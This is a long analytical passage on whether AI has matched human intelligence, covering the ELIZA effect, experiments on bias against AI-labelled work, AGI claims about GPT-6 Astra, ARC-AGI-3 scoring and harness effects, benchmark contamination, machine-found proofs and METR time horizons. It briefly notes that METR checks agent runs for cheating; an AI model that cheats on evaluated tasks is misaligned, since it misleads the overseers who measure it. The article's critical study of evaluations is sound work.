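Believers have many motives too, and money is the most obvious. Rosenberg runs an AI company, Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and Brockman announced the "AGI era" at a product launch. Sceptics can also profit from their opinions, though the sums are much smaller. Bender's essay ends with an advertisement for her book *The AI Con*.

Status and hope also motivate belief in superintelligence. Bratton remarks that predictions of doom attract people in the industry because, if AI could end humanity, whoever is in charge of it must be very important. Other believers hope that AI will cure diseases or end poverty, which may give someone who is ill or poor a stronger motive to believe than any professor has to doubt.

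Believers are also prone to the *ELIZA effect*, the tendency to see a mind in fluent text. It is named after a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum released in 1966. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by finding a keyword in what the user typed and applying a fixed rule to reply. If you mentioned your mother, it might ask about your family. It had no knowledge of mothers, but users became attached to it and treated it as though it had feelings. This troubled Weizenbaum so much that he later wrote a book against it.

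Krašovec thinks the ELIZA effect and the AI effect both come from people using human intelligence as the measure of all intelligence. Some credit a machine with a mind because it seems human, and others deny it has any intelligence because it isn't human. He adds that the ELIZA effect was common when programs were weak, and that denial has become more common as they have improved. In 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said the language model LaMDA was sentient, most people responded with scorn.

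A modern language model can produce a much stronger ELIZA effect than ELIZA did, because it learned to write from an enormous amount of human text. It can be just as fluent when it is wrong as when it is right. The impression a model makes in conversation is therefore weak evidence of its ability. Success at tasks that aren't judged by a reader's impression, such as writing proofs that pass a proof checker, is much stronger evidence.

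### What people value after reading about AI

Psychologists have tested how people react to the idea that machines are catching up. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford University, first asked 200 people to rate how capable humans and AI were of each of 20 human traits (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?*). The raters saw only a small gap on ten of the traits, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and a large gap on the other ten, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love.

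The researchers then had about 800 people read an article. Half read about the AI revolution and half about the remarkable attributes of trees. Afterwards everyone rated how essential each trait is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human traits as more essential. Three further studies brought the total to 5,111 people, and in one of them merely mentioning that AI was advancing produced the same effect.

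The published summaries give the direction of this shift but not its size. An experiment with about 400 people in each group will usually detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists consider small. So the result could be reliable even if most people's opinions changed only slightly.

Santoro and Monin call their finding the "AI effect", but it differs from McCorduck's. They had expected people to downgrade the traits that machines share, but they report that people who had read about AI still considered logic and language just as essential to being human. Those ratings should have fallen if the public moved its standards whenever a machine succeeded. The participants also weren't making a factual mistake, because someone can decide that love matters more than they thought without taking a view on what computers can do.

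Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT appeared, and they wonder whether people who use such systems every day still feel threatened. A later experiment, *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024), suggests a different reaction among people who had just been exposed to ChatGPT. According to a summary by the developmental psychologist Pilyoung, they became more doubtful that the human mind is unique, both in what it can do and in its capacity to feel. If they had simply been defending human uniqueness against a threat, they would have become more convinced of it.

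*AI-induced dehumanization* reports another effect that defensiveness doesn't predict. When machines showed social and emotional skills, people attributed humanlike minds to them and then judged actual people to be less human, which led to mistreatment. The effect reversed when the machine had abilities that no human has. How people respond to a capable machine seems to depend heavily on which abilities it has.

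### The same work with a different label

In a larger group of experiments, researchers show people a poem or picture and vary only what they believe about who made it. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reports four such experiments with 1,708 people in all. Participants liked the same artwork less when it was labelled as made by AI, and the bias was stronger in people who believed that only humans can be creative. This is probably the best experimental support for the claim that sceptics are unwilling to believe machines can match human intelligence, because it links a belief in human uniqueness to a harsher judgement of identical work.

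The largest set of experiments is about writing. For *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people, and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results later. In one experiment, 1,440 Americans, representative of the population by age, race and gender, evaluated poems by ChatGPT. Across the experiments, people gave lower ratings when they believed that AI had written a text or helped with it. According to Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works, the average drop was 6.2%, which would lower a story's score from 5.0 to about 4.7.

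The researchers traced the penalty to people finding the writing less authentic when they thought a machine had produced it. People can react this way without being prejudiced about what machines are able to do. A birthday letter from a friend means less if you learn that their secretary wrote it, even though the words are the same and you don't doubt that secretaries can write.

For visual art, De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, combined the results of earlier experiments in a meta-analysis:

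| What people judged | Studies | Average effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Basic visual qualities, such as colour | 6 | Small and negative |
| Feelings about the work, such as beauty or awe | 27 | Small and negative |
| Meaning, skill and creativity | 26 | Moderate and negative |

The bias against AI art was weaker in younger people, and weaker in laboratories and galleries than online. De Rooij told Dolan (*Bias against AI art is so deep*, 2026) that it nearly vanished in some settings. De Rooij compares it to the early hostility to photography and suspects it may pass in the same way. Many of the experiments described AI as an independent artist, although artists mostly use it as a material. That description may have provoked stronger reactions than people would have in a real gallery.

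Samo (2023) notes that in early studies, people tended to prefer human-made art even when nobody told them which works were human-made. Labels can't explain that preference, so at least in those studies, some of the difference may have been in the pictures themselves.

*The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation* (Malecki et al., 2025) comes closest to testing whether the dislike affects people's beliefs about machines. People again appreciated art less when they thought AI had made it. But seeing the supposed AI art made no significant difference to how much of a mind they attributed to AI, or to their opinion of AI and of careers in art. Evidently, people can like a picture less because AI made it and still think no less of AI.

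### Why this says little about expert critics

These experiments give fairly good evidence that many members of the public care whether a person made something, and that news about AI can shift what they value about being human. The experiments don't show that such feelings cause anyone to reject evidence about what machines can do. To test that directly, researchers could give people two equally sound studies, one concluding that a model can reason and the other that it can't, and see whether readers find more faults in the study whose conclusion they dislike. They would also need to test believers in the same way.

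A small average effect can't show whether a label influenced a particular person's rating. If a label lowers ratings by a fifth of a standard deviation, a random person who saw it will give a lower rating than a random person who didn't only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

Expert critics, unlike the participants, have usually studied the systems for years, and they publish arguments that other people can check. They can still fool themselves, and Turing may have been right that people who live by thinking have the most to lose. But a wish to keep humans special is an unlikely motive for many of the best-known critics, who doubt the method but have spent their careers trying to build machines that think. Yann LeCun, who calls language models a dead end, has raised about a billion dollars to build a different kind of intelligent machine. Richard Sutton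 expects superintelligence, and Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit rules, not to give up on AI.

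## Whether machines have already matched people on tests

Critics such as LeCun and Sutton argue about how to build a machine that thinks as well as we do, but others say that companies have already built one. Their evidence is mostly test results, some of them remarkable. The strength of this evidence depends on what each test measures and on whether the answers were in the machine's training data.

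### The case that it has already happened

Four academics at the University of California San Diego made the most careful version of this case in *Nature* in February 2026. They are the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the machine learning researcher Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on both philosophy and data science. According to Johnson, they start from how we judge people. Nobody gives a new colleague a single decisive test of general intelligence. We watch what they can do, and become more confident as they manage harder things. The four academics sort the evidence about machines in the same way, into three tiers:

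1. At the Turing-test level, a system has basic literacy and can hold an adequate conversation.
2. At the expert level, it performs like an olympiad gold medallist, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about practical and creative matters.
3. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They concluded that the leading language models had already reached the first two tiers. In an experiment from March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they recognised the actual humans. They also argued that the third tier isn't necessary for intelligence, because hardly any person reaches it and we still consider people intelligent.

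They also argue that many things people demand of an intelligent machine, such as perfection or a body, are not part of intelligence. Stephen Hawking, for example, interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. An octopus can control eight arms independently and we can't, but nobody considers us less intelligent for that. Chen summarises their position as "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

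This works well against anyone who expects perfection, but less well for continual learning, which nearly everyone can do and today's models mostly can't. A patient with brain damage who can no longer form new memories may still be intelligent, so a defender could say that continual learning is common among intelligent beings but not required for intelligence. Most employers still wouldn't hire the patient, which is probably why people who care about jobs and people who care about minds give different answers.

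### Objections to judging by output

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, replied in *Nature* that it is a mistake to treat people and language models as two black boxes and compare what comes out. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. We get the concept of intelligence from human beings, and we have no other explanation for what they do.
2. We do have another explanation for what language models do, because engineers built them to predict text by statistical means.
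3. That explanation is sufficient, so we have no need to add intelligence to it.
4. To show that a machine is intelligent, someone would need evidence that its known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

Step 4 sets a test that no machine could ever pass, because a machine's mechanism accounts for whatever it does. The same is presumably true of us, and people wouldn't stop being intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained every step by which a brain produces speech. Step 2 also claims too much. "Predicting text" describes what developers train a network to do, not how the trained network does it, just as "leaving descendants" describes what natural selection favoured but doesn't explain how anyone proves a theorem. Bergen says that researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

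The philosopher P. D. Magnus objects to the question itself. In *Turing cycles*, a blog post from February 2026, Magnus calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so machines have it in one sense and lack it in another. Magnus adds that "AGI" makes people think of C-3PO, even when a writer carefully defines it as something more modest. This seems right, and it is a good reason to ask about one ability at a time. But the question still has meaning, because it would be odd to keep calling the answer complicated if a machine did better than most people at all of these abilities.

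Each side accuses the other of moving the standard. When Agüera y Arcas and Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI was already here, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023), accusing them of "an epic act of goal-post shifting". Marcus and Davis pointed out that the models of the time couldn't reliably multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess, though such examples have dated quickly. They also argued that something can be useful for far more than its makers intended without being intelligent. The World Wide Web began as a way to share scientific papers, and people now shop on it. But people supply the intelligence on the web, whereas a language model writes the essay or program itself.

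### "AGI has arrived"

The claim reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, wrote on 6 September that "AGI has arrived," according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer*. Nvidia makes the chips that Astra trained on, and Huang promised another 400,000 of them in the same announcement. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) noted that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns that same day. TechSpot pointed out that Huang had already declared in March that AGI had arrived, and had also called the milestone senseless on a call with investors.

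Neither Brockman nor Huang said what definition or test they had in mind, so AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, compared Astra with the tests that people have proposed. It found no generally accepted test. Some of the proposed tests need a robot. In Steve Wozniak's coffee test, for example, a machine has to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. In computer scientist Nils Nilsson's employment test, a machine has to do the jobs that people get paid for. The only evidence on Turing's imitation game came from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities researchers have proposed.

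Astra's scores on ordinary benchmarks are hard to compare with human performance. With tools, it got 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields. Probably no single person could score that high, because nobody is an expert in so many subjects, though the same percentage would be mediocre on a school exam. A percentage depends on how hard the questions are, so without a human score on the same questions, we can't tell whether a machine has matched anyone.

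Gary Marcus answered Huang with a more demanding standard. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had earlier agreed on ten tasks and agreed that success in at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Seven of the tasks are to follow the plot of a new film, do the same with a new novel, write accurate short biographies, master an unfamiliar video game, write legal briefs without inventing cases, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check. The other three are to write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, and make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

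A machine that did everything except the three prize-winning tasks would score seven, one short of passing. To pass, it has to do something that only a handful of people ever do, so almost everyone would fail too. The tasks are therefore a good test of whether machines can do the most impressive things people do, but failing them doesn't show that a machine falls short of an ordinary person. Machines have made the most progress on turning proofs into checkable form, which they now do regularly, and on learning unfamiliar games.

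### What a player faces in ARC-AGI-3

The best-known test of learning unfamiliar games is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize organisation launched in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, and nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. A player might press a key, see a blue block move left, notice that it stops at grey cells, and guess that the block has to reach the yellow square in the corner. The first level is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine the rules the player has already learned.

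According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper describing the test, the designers left out words, numbers and familiar pictures such as keys or flowers. Players should need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. The designers also ran a program that pressed buttons at random, and accepted a level only if the program completed it no more than once in 10,000 tries.

The score depends on how few actions a player needs. For each level it is

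S = (h / a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the machine took. If the baseline is 10 actions and a machine needs 20, it gets 25% for the level, and if it needs 100, it gets 1%. It can earn a small bonus for beating the baseline, but never more than 100% for a whole game. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so a machine that plays the first three as efficiently as people and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

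ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept the games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%. The baseline for a level comes from the middle of the range among people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who gave up. A machine that matches the baseline therefore does better than the average person who tried the game.

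When the test came out, the best model scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 two weeks later, and close to full marks for Astra at the beginning of September. With the more generous of two set-ups, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more trial and error than people, even on games they solved.

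The score counts only actions, though. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a model can think for any length of time between moves without losing points. Astra also cost far more than a person. Its best run cost about $18,800, or some $340 a game if it played each of the 55 games in that set once. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. If AGI means learning any skill as efficiently as a human can, Astra met that standard for these games when efficiency is measured in actions, but not when it is measured in money.

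### Why the same model got 62.7% and 99.9%

Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which kept only the model's own notes from one move to the next. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's settings, which also preserved its hidden reasoning and compressed the record when it grew too long instead of dropping it.

Playing with the standard harness is a little like playing chess with severe amnesia and a notebook, because the model can't remember its earlier thinking and has to rely on notes. A careful note-taker can still do quite well, and Astra invented a compact shorthand for recording where things were and which moves to make next. But the human players in the test could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

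ARC Prize also varied how much Astra reasoned before each move. With the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With OpenAI's settings, it always scored above 96%, even with the extra reasoning switched off. This suggests that the improvement came more from keeping a better record of the game than from thinking harder about each move.

When OpenAI launched Astra, it reported a score of 99.9% on the test. Constantin (2026) disputed that the model deserved the credit, in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The score depended on both the model and the harness settings. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described applying the same settings to the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which then finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Its scores tripled but were still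 far below Astra's.

A harness can also contain its programmer's own insights, and then a high score would be partly the programmer's work. Researchers at Duke University studied a few of the public games and then built a harness around Claude Opus 4.6. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings that are open to every customer. By that rule the 99.9% score is legitimate, and ARC Prize now publishes both figures.

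Newer models show the same gap, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a report on results that came out on 4 December:

| Model | Notes only | With the developer's settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score with notes only, at 81.2%. So as of December 2026, machines have matched people on these games when they can remember what they were doing, and have come fairly close when they can't.

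### What a full score leaves open

ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a full score wouldn't prove AGI, and it repeated this when Astra nearly got one. Unlike starting a business or bringing up a child, each game has fixed rules, no element of chance and a definite way to win. ARC Prize uses its tests to find what people can still do more easily than machines, so when machines pass one, it looks for another gap. ARC-AGI-4, which it plans to release in early 2027, is about inventing new ideas.

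ARC Prize announced this position before any model had scored above 1%, which makes it harder to dismiss as a refusal to accept the result. By its definition, a machine must be able to learn a small game in twenty minutes to have general intelligence, but a machine that can do this may still lack many other things.

The meaning of the early failures is less clear. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that the scores depend on perception rather than planning. Models receive the picture as rows of numbers, and a person who had to play from a printout of 4,096 numbers would do badly too. *ARC-AGI-3* disputes this, because Claude Opus 4.6 solved a game from the same input once the researchers supplied a good strategy. But a strategy can tell a model what to look for, so this result doesn't completely separate perception from planning.

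Scores on the older ARC tests, in which people work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, give another reason for caution. In October, a version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, which consists of single puzzles of this kind, but 5.81% on the newer ARC-AGI-3, which consists of long games. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.55%. Ordinary people can do both tests. The change in format must explain part of the gap, but the tests' makers also suspect that developers' models had, in effect, been trained for the older tests.

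### Contamination and broken questions

ARC Prize kept its official puzzles secret so that models couldn't see the answers in training. However, a developer can take the public examples, have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions by computer and train on them, which makes the secret puzzles largely familiar to the trained model. In ARC-AGI-1 and 2, each colour has a number. ARC Prize sent Google's Gemini 3 only the numbers, but in its reasoning the model correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model had trained on a good deal of ARC material, whether or not anyone intended it.

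The 110 secret games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately different from the 25 public ones, which makes practice less useful. But a developer could still train a model on thousands of home-made games, and outsiders can't inspect the training data to check. The rise from 0.50% to 100% in eight months therefore may not be entirely due to better general learning.

Contamination is easier to see in SWE-bench Verified, which was for a time the standard benchmark for programming. It consists of real faults that users reported in public software. A model gets the code and the report, and it succeeds if its changes pass the project's own automatic tests. The best systems scored around 80%. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop using the benchmark. As Landgrebe and Smith recount, its researchers had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found material flaws in 82 of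 them (59.4%). Some working solutions failed the automatic tests. The researchers also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

These faults push the score in different directions:

| Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| The automatic tests reject some correct solutions | Too low |
| The description leaves out something the tests require | Too low, unless the model remembers the official solution |
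| The automatic tests accept some wrong solutions | Too high |
| The solutions are in the training data | Too high |

Together, the second and fourth faults can favour memorisation over skill. If the tests require a function with a particular name that the description never mentions, a model that has memorised the official solution will pass, but a good programmer who has never seen it will fail.

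The 59.4% applies only to the problems that the model often failed. The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the full set of 500. A model that failed those and solved all the others would score about 84%, so a score of 80% might reflect nearly perfect work on the sound problems or memorization of the published answers. Because the researchers looked at failures, they were bound to find mostly faults that make scores too low. Tests that wrongly accept bad solutions would be among the problems that the model passed.

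When SWE-bench Pro came out, leading models scored only about 23% on this harder benchmark, which includes private code that isn't on the internet. Landgrebe and Smith take the drop as a sign that models can't handle what is new to them, though they concede that the problems are also longer and more difficult. As further evidence of contamination, they cite an experiment in which researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and some commercial models could guess what it had said. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects contamination in all its forms.

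Companies can also inflate a score without contamination. Landgrebe and Smith cite a study of Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Some companies had privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result. If ten equally good versions each get a score with a typical random error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average.

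This is a good reason to distrust small differences between models and old public benchmarks altogether. It is a weaker reason to think that models have no general ability, because a student who has seen some of the exam questions may also understand the subject. Researchers can test for general ability by giving models problems whose answers nobody yet knows.

### Mathematics that nobody had solved

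In the second half of 2026, AI systems solved a series of famous open problems in mathematics. They can't have copied the solutions, because nobody had solved these problems before.

The best known is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In one form, the hypothesis is that the number of primes up to x never differs from a certain simple estimate by more than roughly the square root of x. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found jointly with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct the next day after several independent checks.

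This computer check removes most of the worries about benchmarks. A fluent but mistaken argument fails, and no judge has to decide how convincing it sounds. People still have to make sure that the statement the computer checked is the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is a tiny part of the 17 million lines.

In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach to the proof until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof shows what a very good mathematician and a model can do together, but not how far Claude would have got with a less expert partner.

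People did less in another case. In 1957 the mathematician Hugo Hadwiger conjectured a limit on how many smaller copies of a shape without dents or holes you need to cover it. In three dimensions the limit is eight, which is how many a cube needs because each smaller cube can cover only one corner. Mathematicians settled the two-dimensional version in 1955, but the three-dimensional one stayed open for about 70 years. According to Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026), researchers at Google and the University of Illinois have now proved it with Gemini 4 Carbon. They used an equivalent problem about how many directions light must come from to illuminate the shape's whole surface. The model found the proof with minimal human involvement, and a second system based on the same model translated it into Lean.

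In December, OpenAI's model disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions by constructing spaces that are spheres in one sense but not in a stricter one. This result makes it very hard to maintain that a model must fail on truly new problems, as the "stochastic parrot" view was supposed to imply. Pravda.ru's *Смоки, которые нельзя растянуть* quotes a Stanford specialist who says the work builds on recent advances in the field. A defender of the parrot view might therefore see it as recombination, but human mathematicians also build on recent advances.

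The San Diego academics' third tier, revolutionary discovery, no longer looks out of reach either. Alexei Khokhlov, a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, says that people posed all these problems and that it is still unknown whether a machine can pose good ones. This is a fair point, and knowing what to ask is much of what makes a great scientist. But it would be a strange requirement for *matching* people, since most people have never posed an important scientific problem.

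Mathematical talent in a machine is also a poor guide to its other abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, when its developers puzzled over why it did so badly on ARC Prize's small games. We would expect a person who could solve the conjecture to manage the games too.

*ARC-AGI-3* offers a partial explanation for this unevenness. It argues that today's reasoning models can automate a field if they already know a lot about it and if something can tell them exactly whether an answer is right. Mathematics is nearly ideal in both respects, because models have read a vast amount of it and a program such as Lean can check each attempt. The paper also claims that human reasoning, by contrast, isn't tied to knowledge of a subject. That probably overstates human ability, since a brilliant lawyer may reason quite badly about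 chemistry. But the second condition does set mathematics apart from most work, where nobody can check an answer so exactly and a mistake may take months to discover.

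## How far test results carry over to long, real work

Most paid work also takes much longer than a test question. A bookkeeper who could answer any exam question but lost track of the accounts halfway through each month would soon be fired. The best-known measure of how well AI systems do longer work is the *time horizon*. It is the length of task that a system completes at a given success rate, such as 50%, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

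### How METR measures a time horizon

METR describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It has three steps:

1. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks as fast as they can, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people need one, two and four hours, it counts the task as a two-hour task.
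2. An AI agent tries each task six times, and software scores the results. People check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve is logistic, and one way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is eight hours and β is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a two-hour task, 50% on an eight-hour task and 20% on a 32-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore only two hours. At 99% reliability, which is closer to what an employer might want, its horizon would be about five minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

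An eight-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. When METR looked at tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Trying again therefore helps only with the inconsistent ones, and only if someone can tell a good result from a bad one.

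### The trend and its error bars

METR's original estimate was that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR revised its tasks and re-tested 14 models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
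| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |

The horizon's doubling time depends on the start date. It was 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. METR published the newest estimates on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

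The exact figures are much less certain than the direction. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top is 13 times the bottom, or nearly four doublings, so the uncertainty about a single model was as large as a year's progress.

The intervals are wide because the best models fail too few of METR's tasks to show at what task length their success rate drops. In January, only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. By May, METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The November report added longer tasks, but these are expensive to calibrate, since having three people do each of 30 week-long tasks would take 90 weeks of skilled work.

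The choice of tasks also affects the measured horizon. The January revision lengthened GPT-5's horizon by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes, although the model hadn't changed.

### What the tasks leave out

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's measurements tell us almost nothing about whether AI will replace office workers. He says the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR itself had listed some ways its tasks differ from real ones. Software must be able to score them, so they rarely call for judgment about what would be worth doing. The agent doesn't have to work with anyone else, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes rarely do lasting damage.

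The objection that METR's contractors are slower than typical experts matters less for the doubling time than for the time horizons themselves. If the contractors take three times as long as a typical expert on every task, then every horizon is three times too long, but the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would be wrong only if the error grew with the length of the task. That could happen, because a newcomer loses more time to unfamiliar surroundings on a big project than on a small one.

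METR also warns against treating its figures as a measure of AI's ability to do jobs. Its contractors know nothing about a project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, not someone who has worked on the code for years. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when software checks it. A program can pass every automatic test and still be unacceptable to colleagues.

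For the November report, METR therefore included some work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Both results fit how developers train these models, since reinforcement learning works best where someone can quickly tell a right answer from a wrong one.

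### What happens inside OpenAI

Companies that use agents every day can check how often the agents succeed at work that someone needed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports on requests from the company's own researchers. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

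The rate varied a great deal with the kind of work. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives a fuller list than OpenAI's summary:

| Task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
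| Writing the code that runs finished models | 25% |

OpenAI warned that better models may not explain the whole rise, because researchers also changed what they asked for. Suppose that half of all requests are for monitoring and half are for writing the code that runs models. At the rates in the table, agents would succeed 52% of the time. If researchers then made three monitoring requests for every coding request, the success rate would rise to 65.5% without any improvement in the models.

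The mix of tasks may have become easier or harder. OpenAI's earlier report, from September, noted that monitoring and technical help had grown particularly fast since January, and agents do best at these tasks. But it also found that researchers were handing over longer and more demanding work, which would hide some of the improvement. Nobody timed people on these tasks. For the September report, OpenAI estimated how long each one would take a person and had an AI classifier judge whether the agent had succeeded.

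The September report also said that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The success rate on tasks of less than a day was only 35%, so the system probably relies heavily on human direction to complete longer ones. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. An agent that needs a little help can still save its user most of a day, but it hasn't matched a colleague who could do the job alone.

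### Naam's 33-fold gap

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with companies' records of real work. Forecasters estimate a newer model's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability. They do this because, among the models METR tested, the horizon doubled with every five points on the index. Naam calculates that agents' 80% horizon is about 16 minutes in OpenAI's data and about nine minutes in similar data from Google. The estimates from the index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

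Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He says the uncertainty in these adjustments doesn't change his conclusions much.

He also compares the data with *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario. Under its forecast for a fast take-off, AI would by now be completing software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take them more than a year. Naam finds that this forecast overestimates the length of the real tasks AI can complete by a factor of more than 100. He credits the project with warning that benchmark times and real times might differ considerably. The project has since changed its forecasts.

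Part of the 33-fold gap may come from how the tasks are timed. METR measures tasks by how long they take someone new to the project, and Naam notes an estimate that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's times are for such experts, the remaining gap could be as small as 3.3-fold, or less than two doublings. The data can't confirm this, because OpenAI's times are estimates too. Researchers may also write vaguer instructions than METR does because they expect to correct the agent as it works, which would lower its unaided success rate.

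### How long a delay would that be?

If horizons keep growing exponentially, a gap in the level becomes a delay. Since 2⁵ is 32, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings. The time real work would need to reach the level that the benchmark estimates have reached today is therefore about five times its doubling time. With each of METR's doubling times, it would be:

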